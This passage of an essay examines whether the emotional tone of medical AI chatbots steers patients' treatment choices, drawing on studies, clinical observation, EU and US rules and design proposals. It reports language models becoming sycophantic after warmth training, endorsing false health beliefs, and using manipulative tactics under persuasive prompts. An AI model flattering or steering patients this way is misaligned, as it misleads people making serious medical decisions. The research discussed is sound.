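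Emotional style had larger effects on advice about whether to seek care. For *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT altered patients' messages in nine ways that should have made no medical difference. A language model rewrote some messages in "colorful" language, to imitate a dramatic patient, and others in "uncertain" language, to imitate an anxious one. Simpler changes included typing errors, extra spaces and exclamation marks. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician or receive a resource such as a test.

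| Change to the message | Shift in advice about managing at home |
|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 points |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 points |
| Typing errors | 7.0 points |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 points |

Colorful language shifted the advice most, but a few stray spaces had about half as much effect, so much of the shift reflects a general fragility unrelated to emotion. A small language model rewrote the messages in colorful language and made them about 10% to 15% longer, so some clinical details may have changed.

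The direction of the shifts is more troubling, because the rate at which models wrongly recommended self-management rose by 5.9 points after the colorful rewriting. A person who describes chest pain dramatically might be more likely to be told that it can wait. MIT News reports that in follow-up work the same kinds of changes did not affect human clinicians' accuracy, which suggests that the messages still contained what a reader needed to know.

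The four models are now old, and newer ones may be steadier. But the contrast with the licensing questions is most likely due to the task. Whether someone should stay at home is a judgement call, and small cues can sway a judgement call more easily than they can change a diagnosis. Choosing between two acceptable operations is even more open, so the patient's tone could influence the reply most on that kind of question, which none of these studies tested.

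### Training a model to be warm

An instruction to be empathetic affects a model only while it is in the prompt, but further training changes the model itself. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five language models to give warmer replies and compared each with its original version. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer that it has good intentions.

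An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives instructions for rewriting replies to sound warmer while preserving "all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content" and keeping additions minimal. The rewrites were meant to convey warmth through, for example, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings, an inclusive "we" and writing as if to a trusted friend. If the rewriting worked as intended, the models learned from examples that were kinder in tone but as accurate as before.

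The warm models nevertheless had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, and their errors included incorrect medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a myth, but a warm model began its answer with "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack" and went on to call the idea fascinating. Such an answer could delay treatment for someone having a heart attack.

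The warm models also became more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with users who are wrong. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report a 40% relative increase in validating false beliefs, so a model that had endorsed 20 false beliefs in 100 would now endorse 28. The trade-off was worst when users expressed vulnerability.

This last result suggests that users' feelings affect models more after warmth training. In the work on emotional prompts, a frightened sentence hardly affected ordinary models on medical exam questions. A hospital that retrains a model to sound kinder should therefore repeat its accuracy tests, because tests of the original model would not show how the new version performs. The new tests should include messages from people who are upset or mistaken.

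Nobody has fully explained why warmth makes models less accurate. One plausible reason is that people who write warmly, as when comforting a friend, tend to avoid contradicting the reader. A model that learns to write this way may learn to agree with users as well. This would also explain why accuracy falls even when the training replies contain correct facts.

This drawback may be avoidable. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also makes models easier to talk into harmful replies. They tried to reduce the problem by pairing warm answers with messages from disagreeable users, which suggests that the choice of training examples matters as well as the warmth. The results from Luo and colleagues also point to a simpler precaution, which is to have the model edit a doctor's text. The model then has a source to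 stay faithful to, and a reviewer can compare the two versions line by line, which isn't possible when a retrained chatbot writes from scratch.

Sycophancy steers patients towards what they already prefer, so it has no fixed direction. Suppose one woman wants a mastectomy because she wrongly thinks that it improves survival, and another wants a lumpectomy because she has heard that radiation is painless and takes a day. A warm model that agrees with both harms both, because each bases her choice on a false belief that the model could have corrected. Yet across many such patients, the pushes towards each operation might cancel out, making the average steering effect zero.

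### Scoring each option separately

Burns and Barone and their colleagues scored whole replies. On that kind of score, the warm and even-handed message to the woman with breast cancer and the warm message that steers her towards lumpectomy could come out the same, since both contain plenty of compassion. A text test for steering has to score what the message attaches the warmth to. The simplest version would rate the pleasantness of the sentences about each operation and take the difference:

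$$\text{tilt} = \text{pleasantness}(\text{lumpectomy sentences}) - \text{pleasantness}(\text{mastectomy sentences})$$

A message's tilt is better compared with that of a flat text containing the same facts than with zero. Almost any classifier will score "removes the whole breast" lower than "keeps most of the breast", just as Barone's classifier rated medical explanations very negative. As an invented example, suppose the flat message scores 0.1 for lumpectomy and −0.3 for mastectomy, a tilt of 0.4, while the steering message scores 0.7 and −0.6, a tilt of 1.3. The facts then account for 0.4 of the steering message's tilt, and its tone adds the other 0.9.

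Testers would have to measure the tilt across many replies, because a single reply could be slanted or fair by chance. In the tests by Yun and colleagues, two answers to an identical question disagreed about a quarter of the time. Testers could also swap the order of the operations in the prompt, and write some questions in the voice of a calm patient and others in the voice of a frightened one. Separately, they could check the replies against a list of risks and benefits to find omissions like those in the nudged consent text. That check needs no participants, because leaving out a bleeding risk is a fault even if it changes nobody's mind.

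The tilt score has to be tested on people before anyone can interpret it. The word "damage" in a message about a knee may have moved many people towards invasive treatment, while 40 seconds of added compassion didn't change women's choices about breast cancer, yet a classifier might well rate the compassion as the larger emotional change. Researchers could test how far to trust the score by showing each of perhaps 20 messages with different tilts to several hundred people and checking whether the messages with the largest tilts also steer people's choices the most. If they do, a hospital could screen thousands of replies cheaply and run experiments only on the doubtful ones. Otherwise, a low tilt would not be evidence that a message doesn't steer the patient.

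## Observation of real consultations and deployed health chatbots

A chatbot that favours one treatment may still favour it less than a doctor would. Recordings of real consultations show what doctors say to patients who are actually ill, though researchers don't control what each patient hears.

### How doctors describe prostate cancer treatments

For most early prostate cancers, men are about equally likely to be alive after 15 years whether they have surgery, radiation or regular monitoring. The cancer spreads about twice as often under monitoring, while surgery and radiation can cause incontinence and erectile dysfunction. The choice therefore depends on the patient's preferences as much as the choice between lumpectomy and mastectomy does.

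In *Use of Persuasive Language in Communication of Risk During Prostate Cancer Treatment*, Naser-Tavakolian, Gale and colleagues (2024) transcribed the consultations of 40 men with ten specialists. They extracted 496 passages about the cancer's likely course, life expectancy or side effects, then shuffled them. Coders read one passage at a time and guessed whether the doctor had recommended aggressive treatment (mainly surgery or radiation) or monitoring. They guessed correctly for 91% of the 256 passages with persuasive language.

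Doctors who recommended aggressive treatment tended to emphasize the danger of the cancer and downplay the side effects, while those who recommended monitoring tended to do the reverse. Some described nearly identical risks in opposite ways.

| Risk | Reassuring description | Alarming description |
|---|---|---|
| Death from the cancer | 14% is "a very low number" | About 15% over 20 years is "scary statistics" |
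| Incontinence | "Just a transient inconvenience" | Urine dripping down the patient's leg as he rides a bicycle |
| Erectile dysfunction | An 80% chance of recovery within a year | A 10% to 20% chance of a permanent, "life altering" complication |

The 91% is less impressive than it sounds. Judging by the published counts, about 79% of the passages came from consultations in which the doctor recommended aggressive treatment, so a coder could have been right that often by always guessing aggressive treatment. The definition of persuasive language was also broad. It included emotive words, anecdotes, missing statistics and even direct recommendations, which reveal the answer without appealing to emotion.

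Some of the slant may also be justified. Doctors who recommended treatment often stressed that the patient had many years to live, which is a good reason to worry more about a slow cancer. The researchers chose cancers with a narrow range of death rates and found similar patterns within each risk group, but the men still differed in age and health. The descriptions in the table are harder to defend because the figures are so close.

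In all 28 consultations with a clear recommendation, the patient chose what the doctor recommended. The doctors' wording may not be the reason, because the men could have trusted the recommendation and ignored the adjectives. Some may also have picked a surgeon because they already wanted surgery, or told the doctor what they preferred before hearing any advice. There were also no doctors whose clear recommendations failed to persuade, so they can't be compared with those who succeeded.

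Doctors also leave out many of the numbers that patients could use to check a doctor's adjectives. *Development and validation of a natural language processing system* reports that, in earlier work, doctors omitted life expectancy or gave no figure for it in 34% of prostate cancer consultations. The same was true of the cancer's likely course in 31% of consultations and of side effects in 62% to 93%. In Olchowska-Kotala's experiments, a doctor's adjective changed ratings even when it accompanied a precise statistic, so adjectives may well have more influence when no statistic is given. A chatbot that reliably gave the figures would be an improvement, even if its tone were no steadier than a doctor's.

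Conversation analysts, who study the order of remarks in recorded talk, have found a subtler way that surgeons prepare patients for advice. *Communication practices that encourage and constrain shared decision making in health‐care encounters*, a systematic review, describes surgeons making "brightside" remarks before advising against an operation. A surgeon may say that something is going well or, more powerfully, pick up on something positive the patient has said. The order of the remarks suggests their purpose, but it can't show whether the patient would have accepted the same advice without them.

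### What doctors believe they are doing

Recordings don't reveal a speaker's aims, so some researchers have asked doctors directly. Brush, Brown and Alexander (2011), in *Critical care physicians' approaches to negotiating with surrogate decisionmakers*, interviewed 14 intensive-care physicians about disagreements with families over withdrawing or withholding life support. The physicians said they adapted their approach to the reason for the disagreement. If a family mistrusted them, they worked on the relationship before returning to the decision. They corrected misunderstandings, gave some families more time, and reminded families to choose as the patient would have. Some also emphasized particular values that they hoped would persuade the family.

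The physicians acknowledged trying to change families' decisions, in what they saw as the patient's interests, but many didn't regard this as persuasion. Some strongly denied persuading anyone and preferred the words "guiding" or "negotiating". Many had seen colleagues go further, for instance by giving misleading information. People usually find it easier to report this about colleagues than about themselves, so the interviews probably understate how often physicians do it. The interviews also can't show whether any of these approaches changed a family's mind.

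Hospitals rely on clinicians to check the wording of AI-drafted patient portal messages before sending them, but a clinician who doesn't notice persuasion in their own speech may also miss it in a draft that favours the treatment they would recommend anyway.

Doctors may also use a single word for several purposes. *Treatable not curable* reports interviews with 24 physicians about why doctors call an incurable cancer "treatable". Some reasons were informative, such as telling the patient that a treatment exists. Others were to give hope, to encourage the patient to accept a recommended treatment, to avoid bad news, or to help the doctor cope. A patient who hears "treatable" can't tell which reason the doctor has. Language models learn from human writing, so they may well pick up this use of the word and give patients false hope, even if nobody decided that the models should encourage treatment.

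### Sympathy in meetings with families

Doctors in intensive care sometimes steer a family's view without first asking for it. *How doctors actually (do not) involve families in decisions*, a qualitative study, found that doctors in adult intensive care told families they needed their input but almost never explicitly asked for their opinion. Doctors in all the units studied, including those for newborns and children, rarely asked families for consent.

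Doctors don't always express sympathy. In recordings of 51 family meetings about life support, made in four hospitals between 2000 and 2002, doctors made an average of 1.6 empathic statements per meeting, and none in a third of the meetings. The most common kind acknowledged how hard it is to decide for somebody else. Doctors offered most of their sympathy unprompted, and only 30% of the statements responded to an emotion that a relative had openly expressed.

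Families were more satisfied with the communication when clinicians made more empathic statements. The statements may not have caused the satisfaction, since clinicians may find it easier to sympathise with families who are already friendly. Satisfaction also doesn't indicate what the families decided. Barnato and Arnold tested the effect of empathy on decisions in a simulation and found no clear effect.

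The comparison with AI is rough, because a family meeting is very different from a typed question. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 offered sympathy in most of their replies to patients without being asked to. Routine use of such models could expose patients to more warmth than they get from many doctors, which would matter if warmth affects decisions.

### Bad news and ratings of empathy

In the Tanco trials, patients rated a doctor with worse news as less compassionate, even though the actors playing the doctor kept the same manner. Tranberg, Ekedahl and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of “bad news” and “neutral/good news” on patients' perception*, looked for the same pattern among 186 cancer outpatients in Sweden. After each appointment, the doctor recorded whether the news had been bad, such as a relapse, or neutral to good. At home, the patient rated the doctor's empathy on a scale from 10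 to 50.

| | Neutral or good news (155 patients) | Bad news (31 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median empathy rating | 48 | 44 |
| Median length of appointment | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Women | 37% | 64% |
| Prostate cancer | 39% | 3% |
| Treatment not aimed at a cure | 33% | 58% |

Patients who got bad news gave slightly lower ratings, although their doctors spent longer with them. The difference in ratings only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and the researchers call the effect small. Many patients gave scores at or near the maximum, which makes real differences harder to see.

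As the table shows, the two groups were very different, and the analysis didn't adjust for this. The lower ratings could reflect the patients' sex, diagnosis or outlook instead of that day's news. They could also be partly deserved. Tranberg and colleagues suggest that a doctor with bad news may concentrate on the message and pay less attention to the patient.

The Tanco trials ruled out that explanation, but they used videos of an imaginary patient. The Swedish patients rated their own doctors after real news. The trials and the Swedish study make up for each other's weaknesses, so together they make it fairly likely that bad news itself lowers empathy ratings somewhat. A chatbot that handles test results after a relapse could therefore get lower empathy ratings than one that books routine check-ups, even if their replies are equally kind.

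### An AI receptionist for cervical screening

Asa is a generative AI receptionist that invites patients to cervical screening over WhatsApp and books their appointments. Say's *North Central London ICB uses WhatsApp with AI for cancer screening appointments* describes a pilot of Asa in Islington. An NHS programme and the drug company MSD fund the pilot, and a nurse and administrators monitor Asa and can step in. In some London communities, fewer than 10% of people respond to screening invitations. The pilot openly aims to raise attendance, so Asa has a persuasive goal.

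For *Patient perceptions of rapport in a health appointment booking chatbot* (2026), Dippold, Ghosh and Mold interviewed seven patients at the trial site and surveyed 300 people eligible for screening. University of Surrey's *Pushy NHS chatbots risk putting patients off screening appointments, researchers warn* (2026) reports that participants who liked the chatbot, Asa, called it "friendly", "kind" and "not forceful". It also reports that several found it easier to tell a female-presenting AI than a male receptionist that they needed to cancel because of their period.

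Many people found a follow-up message within 24 hours intrusive, and some heard "Let's book you in" as aggressive. The phrase is cheerful, but it assumes that the patient has already agreed. A friendly tone doesn't remove that pressure and may make refusing feel ruder. "Would you like to book?" would be just as polite without assuming agreement.

Asa also told people that they could "chat to me as if I am a real person". Many found this suspicious, although "as if" implies that Asa isn't a real person. The most consistent complaints in the study were ethical concerns about data security, impersonation and the blurred line between human and machine. A true statement about being an AI can still leave people uneasy, which is relevant to regulators writing disclosure duties.

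The study recorded what people thought of Asa's messages, not whether they attended screening. The concern in the press release's headline, that pushy chatbots may put patients off screening, is reasonable but untested. Someone who finds a reminder irritating may still book. It is also unclear from the published summary whether the 300 people surveyed had ever used Asa, so many may have been judging sample messages.

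University of Surrey's *Can adaptive language save lives?* reports that the researchers reviewed 100 conversations and passed recommendations to the company behind Asa. Conversations like these could show where people stop replying, such as after a second reminder, but not whether the reminder caused them to stop. Asa sends reminders mainly to people who haven't answered, and those people were already less likely to book. The pilot could test the effect of wording by randomly assigning patients to "Let's book you in" or "Would you like to book?" and counting how many in each group attend.

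### Patients' diaries of using language models

Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, followed 25 patients in China through decisions larger than booking an appointment. The patients had conditions ranging from migraine to breast cancer. For four weeks, they kept diaries of how they used language models such as Doubao and DeepSeek alongside their medical care. They wrote 587 entries and then gave interviews.

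Every participant said they got emotional support from a model, and more than half of the daily entries mentioned it. Much of the comfort came from information. A woman who was flustered before an operation under general anaesthetic asked the model about the preparations and risks and felt "much more at ease". She said friends could offer kind words, but the model also gave specific advice. Another participant said a doctor's frown made her heart skip a beat, whereas the model was gentler.

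Models could also cause alarm. A participant with an ear problem wrote on the first day that a model had warned of possible damage to the cranial nerves and "made my condition sound so serious". In her third entry, she credited the warning with making her go to hospital at once for an examination. She turned out to have a perforated eardrum, so the visit was sensible. By day 10, she complained that the model kept telling her to see a doctor when she wanted advice on looking after herself at home.

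This is the study's clearest account of a worrying message leading to action, but it can't show whether the tone or the facts persuaded her. A possible nerve injury is alarming even when mentioned calmly. Cao and colleagues worked from the diaries and interviews and didn't analyse the conversations word for word, so nobody can check whether the warning was exaggerated.

Reports of treatment decisions have the same gap. A woman with thyroid cancer wrote that a model's comparison of three operations gave her "important reference points" for choosing between them. A few warm adjectives in such a comparison could sway a patient's decision, but nobody can check how evenly the model described the operations.

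In another case, a model may have helped a patient resist pressure from a doctor. A woman with a disease of the uterus said her doctor wanted to schedule surgery that day, because otherwise there would be no bed. She decided she needed time to discuss it with the model and her family. The shortage of beds may have been real, and waiting may have been unwise, but the example shows that a chatbot can give a patient a reason to slow down instead of adding to the pressure.

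Some participants grew very attached. One, who had rarely used a language model before, came to compare it to "an old friend" who, unlike many doctors, didn't talk down to her. Others found the sympathy formulaic. The woman with the ear problem compared the model to a serial flirt who repeats the same lines to everyone. In *Walk in Patient's Perspectives on Intake Chatbots* (2024), the amount of empathy likewise affected how sincere patients thought a chatbot was.

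Cao and colleagues warn of "misplaced calm", in which a gentle and thorough answer reassures someone who needs urgent care. They present this as a risk but don't describe a case of it. Diaries are a poor way to find one, because a wrongly reassured patient will record feeling better and may not learn of the mistake within four weeks.

The participants weren't typical patients either. Their average age was 25, nearly all had degrees, and all had used language models before. They were paid $1.50 a day, but only for days when they consulted a model or a doctor, which may have encouraged them to ask more questions. Short appointments in crowded Chinese hospitals may also have made an unhurried chatbot more appealing than it would be elsewhere. The study is good evidence that people use these models for comfort during serious decisions, but weak evidence of how often they do.

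### The missing link between tone and treatment

None of these studies of chatbots in use links a chatbot's tone to the treatments patients chose. The closest evidence is a few diary entries, which do not include the messages that prompted them. Field data therefore do not show whether warm or alarming chatbots are changing treatment decisions.

Collecting more conversations wouldn't by itself show whether tone affects patients' choices. Suppose 100 frightened women and 100 calm women ask a chatbot about breast surgery, and it replies warmly to 80 of the frightened women and 20 of the calm ones. Suppose also that 60% of the frightened women and 30% of the calm ones choose mastectomy whatever the chatbot writes. Of the 100 women who got a warm reply, 54 would choose mastectomy, compared with 36 of the 100 who got a plain one. The 18-point gap in this invented example comes entirely from fear.

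Researchers could adjust for fear if they could measure it well, but a few typed sentences may not show how frightened a patient is. They could make a better comparison when a model's tone changes suddenly, because frightened and calm patients would both get the new version on the same day. Even then, an update that makes a model warmer may also change the facts it gives, as happened when Ibrahim and colleagues retrained models to be warm.

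The most convincing field study would randomly vary the tone of a chatbot's replies to consenting patients, check that the facts stayed the same, and track which treatment the patients had. ChatGPT users in the United States can already connect their medical records, so OpenAI could in principle match the wording of its replies to the operations that consenting users later had.

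## Rules and designs for keeping an AI's tone from steering patients

Regulators and AI developers have written rules on manipulation without a field study of that kind. Most of these rules target lies, undisclosed use of AI or serious injury, which are easier to define than slanted wording. That leaves much of the work of controlling tone to hospitals and software designers, who have several proposals to choose from but little evidence from patients.

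### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited harmful manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. A company that breaks it can face a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

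1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines aren't binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, but they show how the Commission reads the law. It reads the ban broadly in some ways, including by covering manipulation that nobody intended. One of its examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because human raters approve of them during training, which resembles the worry about rewarding a model for perceived empathy. True statements aren't automatically safe either, because European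 consumer law already treats accurate information as misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

The rule would probably still not cover the two adverbs in the message about breast surgery. The third condition requires a substantial impact on behaviour, and the impact of "happily" is likely to be minor. The fourth condition, harm, is also difficult to meet, since survival is the same after both operations. A lawyer could reply that a woman who loses a breast she would otherwise have kept has suffered a serious and irreversible harm, and I think a court might well accept that in a clear case. But if a slanted message changed the decisions of 5 women in 100, the harm to those five could be large, yet nobody could tell which five they were.

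Akbulut and colleagues also argue for measuring harms below the Act's threshold, because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, recommend interpreting the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high, and they require the effects on individuals to be significant in every case.

The ban also exempts lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. To qualify, a system should be open about its objectives, give relevant and accurate information, and leave people able to evaluate that information. These conditions would weigh against exempting the warm message that disguises a recommendation of lumpectomy as sympathy. But they don't require a system to describe every option in the same tone, so a chatbot could say that it favours lumpectomy and then use warm language only for that operation.

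A separate exception protects lawful practices in medical treatment. The Commission gives the example of subliminal techniques used in psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation with the patient's explicit consent. In that example the patient has already accepted the treatment, so it doesn't support extending the exception to consent software used by, for instance, a woman who is still choosing between two operations.

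### Reading emotions from a face or from a sentence

The AI Act bans the use of software to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats such software as high-risk elsewhere. However, the Commission reads these rules as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* likewise notes that inferring emotions from written text falls outside the ban.

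The Act's rules on emotion recognition wouldn't cover most of the health chatbots discussed so far, because they work from text. Suppose a patient types "I can't stop shaking." Software that infers fear from her uneven keystrokes counts as emotion recognition under the Act, but software that infers it from her words doesn't, even though either could use her fear to push her towards an operation.

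A voice assistant for patients would be covered. The workplace ban wouldn't apply to a patient phoning a clinic, just as it doesn't apply to a call centre's customers. But the clinic would have to tell patients about the emotion recognition, and the system would eventually have to meet the duties for high-risk AI.

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace could cover the "empathic" decision support system that monitors clinicians through a webcam. A European hospital would then need the medical or safety exception to use it. The hospital could argue that clearer explanations help patients, but adapting software to a doctor's stress is very different from diagnosing or treating someone. The Act's preamble also cites serious concerns about the reliability of emotion recognition, and this system misclassified about a quarter of acted facial expressions.

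### Duties to disclose

The European Union postponed some of the AI Act's duties in 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments took effect on 27 July. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The duty to tell users they are talking to a chatbot kept its original date, as confirmed by the law firm Cobalt and by *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

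| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on emotion recognition at work or in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for standalone high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2028 |

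The ninth prohibition on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, which takes effect in December 2026, concerns sexual imagery and is unrelated to medical tone.

A notice that a chatbot is an AI system addresses impersonation, but it doesn't tell the patient whether the chatbot has a goal, has detected her fear or describes one operation more favorably than another. The AI receptionist in the London screening pilot was openly an AI, and people still found "Let's book you in" pushy.

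American states have also relied heavily on disclosure. A California law in force since January 2025, AB 3030, requires clinics and doctors' offices to label messages about a patient's clinical information if generative AI wrote them, and to explain how to reach a human. The label isn't required if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. This exemption makes sense for factual mistakes, which a clinician may catch, but it's less helpful for tone, because a slant that the clinician misses reaches the patient with no label. The law applies only to healthcare providers, so it doesn't cover a general chatbot that someone consults at home.

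Another California law, AB 489, bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional. That removes one source of unearned authority, but it still allows emotional language that doesn't imply a licence, such as "I'm so glad there's a gentler way through this." Texas requires healthcare providers to disclose their use of AI in treatment, but its ban on manipulation covers only systems intended to incite self-harm, violence or crime. Illinois goes furthest on emotion by prohibiting therapists from using AI to detect clients' emotions or to communicate with them therapeutically, but this protection applies only to psychotherapy clients and not, for example, to a surgeon's patients.

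### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers' own rules address the problem more directly. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has forbidden models from pursuing an agenda of their own by steering users. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis, which cover most of the faults in the nudged consent text for the cancer trial.

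The word "agenda" is the weak point in the Model Spec's rule. A model that has picked up the habit of writing "sadly" before "mastectomy" has no agenda. If a recruiter's prompt tells a model to gently encourage patients to join a trial, the agenda is the recruiter's. Other parts of the Model Spec may stop the model from deceiving patients in that case, but the rule against having an agenda wouldn't obviously apply.

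Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is stricter about emotional language. It allows Claude to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also rules out exploiting psychological weaknesses, and treats Claude's reluctance to disclose how it is influencing someone as a sign that something has gone wrong. These rules closely match three of the five questions for an emotional statement, those on accuracy, relevance and openness.

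The test is less useful for checking evenness, where I'd expect most steering to get through. "Many women are relieved to keep their breast" and "Many women are relieved to avoid radiation" are both accurate and relevant, and neither is anything to hide. A reply that includes only one of them can pass the test sentence by sentence and still favour one operation. Anthropic tells Claude not to mislead through selective emphasis but allows compassionate emphasis, and the two are hard to tell apart when the patient is frightened.

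Neither document is a law, and writing down a rule doesn't guarantee that a trained model follows it. Developers such as Google, which included results in the documentation for Gemini 3, test for manipulation. But Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much it changed people's minds, so developers can't assume that removing recognisable tactics also removes the effect on choices.

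### Borrowing from patient decision aids

People who write leaflets and websites for patients have worked on presenting information in a balanced way for much longer. A decision aid explains the options for a medical decision and helps patients consider what matters to them. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, which researchers and clinicians first published in 2006, require an aid to present the positive and negative features of each option in equal detail. The standards also recommend giving statistics in both positive and negative frames, such as survival and death, and including a range of good and bad experiences if the aid uses patients' stories.

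These standards would catch the unemotional message that gives five points in favour of lumpectomy and only one against it. They would be less reliable with this invented pair of sentences:

> After a lumpectomy, many women feel enormous relief at still having their breast. After a mastectomy, some women report satisfaction with the outcome.

Each operation gets one positive sentence of similar length, but only one of the sentences sounds like good news. A reviewer might object, but a rule about equal detail doesn't make the fault obvious. The requirement for a range of stories is the closest to a rule about tone. Designers could extend it by asking reviewers to compare the feelings attached to each option as well as the number of facts.

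A chatbot creates a further difficulty because the patient decides what to ask. A woman who asks six questions about radiation should get six answers, and equal detail about mastectomy would waste her time. The software could show a fixed comparison of the operations before the conversation begins and again before she decides. Experts could check the comparison against the standards once, and the conversation could follow her questions. The chatbot could still undermine the comparison later, but she would have a balanced account to return to.

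Much current work on AI consent concentrates on facts. *Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven uses, from plain-language rewriting to consent chatbots, and highlights invented information, omissions and demographic bias among the main failures. If a hospital can check only a few things, these are the right ones. But a committee that checked nothing else could still approve a complete and accurate text that makes one option sound dreadful.

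### Five safeguards for consent to research

In a study by Rudra and colleagues, consent texts left out two serious risks when the prompt asked for a nudge. The researchers propose safeguards for this kind of software. TU Braunschweig lists five of them, and the table adds the main weakness I see in each.

| Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Make neutrality the default | People can disagree about which wording is neutral |
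| Control who writes prompts, and ban framing meant to recruit | A model may slant its text without a prompt that asks for it |
| Have independent experts examine any tuning of the model | A developer can update the model without telling the hospital |
| Have ethics committees document prompts, outputs and safeguards | Routine operations don't normally go through an ethics committee |
| Map which interventions are permissible | Someone still has to decide where persuasion begins |

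Controlling the prompt is the measure with the best evidence. Akbulut and colleagues simulated policy conversations and found that the model used manipulative tactics far less often when its task was to help the user decide than when it had a persuasive goal. If anything similar holds in medicine, removing a recruitment target from the prompt would do more good than adding "be neutral" and leaving the target in. Removing the target also takes little work, and an auditor can check that it's gone by reading a page of instructions.

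Good evidence also supports independent examination of how models are tuned, since training them to be warm made them less accurate. Few hospitals tune their own models, so for most, the practical version would be to rerun a standard set of patient questions whenever the supplier changes the model and compare the new replies with the old ones.

A hospital could settle many arguments in advance by listing what its software may and may not say to patients. It might allow the software to acknowledge fear and repeat a priority the patient has stated, but not to praise her for leaning towards either option. Unlike "Be neutral", these rules are specific enough for a reviewer to apply to a transcript.

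### Letting patients choose the manner

Some patients want a doctor who takes charge, and others want the figures and time alone to think. Zohny and colleagues argue that patients' autonomy gives them a reason to want a say in which approach they get. A language model can switch manners on request more easily than a human doctor can. A patient could try several to find one that suits her, or tell the system beforehand how much persuasion she will accept.

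The proposal is attractive because no default tone would suit every patient. Halpern's paralysed businessman, for example, hated gentleness and responded to firmness, while another patient might need comfort. Letting patients choose the manner also makes its influence more open, since a patient who has asked for a persuasive doctor knows she will get one.

Zohny and colleagues acknowledge the main risk, an echo chamber. A patient who values independence may pick the informative style, and then nobody challenges a false belief she already held. A hesitant patient may pick an authoritative style and get into the habit of deferring. They point out that patients now get whichever doctor they happen to get, which may protect them from this by exposing them to different approaches. They don't think this justifies leaving the match to chance, and I agree, because a patient who finds one doctor overbearing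 isn't helped much by the possibility that the next one will be vague.

Researchers have built customised versions of GPT-4 that might reduce the risk. One explains the trade-offs of each style before the patient chooses, and another plays devil's advocate against the patient's preferences. They also suggest using a second model to check whether the first has moved from persuasion into manipulation. They haven't tested these designs with patients, and acknowledge that they don't know whether a model instructed to persuade would start presenting facts selectively.

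There is some sign that style and substance are hard to separate. GPT-4 recommended mastectomy in one style and lumpectomy in another. Even its informative doctor told the patient that mastectomy "may provide peace of mind", though it also called lumpectomy less invasive. Wanting a decisive doctor doesn't mean wanting a mastectomy. Before letting patients choose a style, a hospital could give the model the same patient with the same stated priorities, generate 100 conversations in each style and count how often it recommends each operation. If the favoured operation changes with the style, a patient's choice of style also affects which treatment the model recommends.

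### Showing clinicians what the model thinks the patient feels

RECAP takes a different approach, by making a chatbot's reading of the patient's emotions visible. Srinivasan, Sarfraz and colleagues (2025), in *RECAP*, divide the writing of a reply into five stages. Their example is a patient who feels sick from chemotherapy, fears that things won't improve and doesn't know what to tell her sons. (The paper doesn't give the patient's sex, but I'll use "her".) The model does the following:

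1. It summarises her situation.
2. It picks three psychological factors. Here it rates her control as low, her support as moderate and her uncertainty as high.
3. It lists emotions that she may be feeling.
4. It rates how likely each one is, with 5 for fear, 4 for guilt and 2 for hope.
5. It writes a reply that acknowledges the strongest feelings before giving any guidance.

A clinician can inspect the ratings and change them before the reply is sent. This makes the handling of emotion more transparent than in a model that learned a sympathetic style in training, because nobody can look inside such a model and correct its estimate that a patient feels guilty.

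Two oncology fellows compared replies to 25 invented patients without knowing which method had produced them. They gave RECAP an average of 3.41 out of 5, compared with 2.93 to 2.95 for three simpler prompts. The advantage nearly disappeared in three-turn conversations, where RECAP scored 3.77 and an ordinary prompt 3.71. These scores reflect two doctors' judgments of reply quality. Nobody measured patients' choices or tested whether clinicians who inspect the emotion ratings catch mistakes in them.

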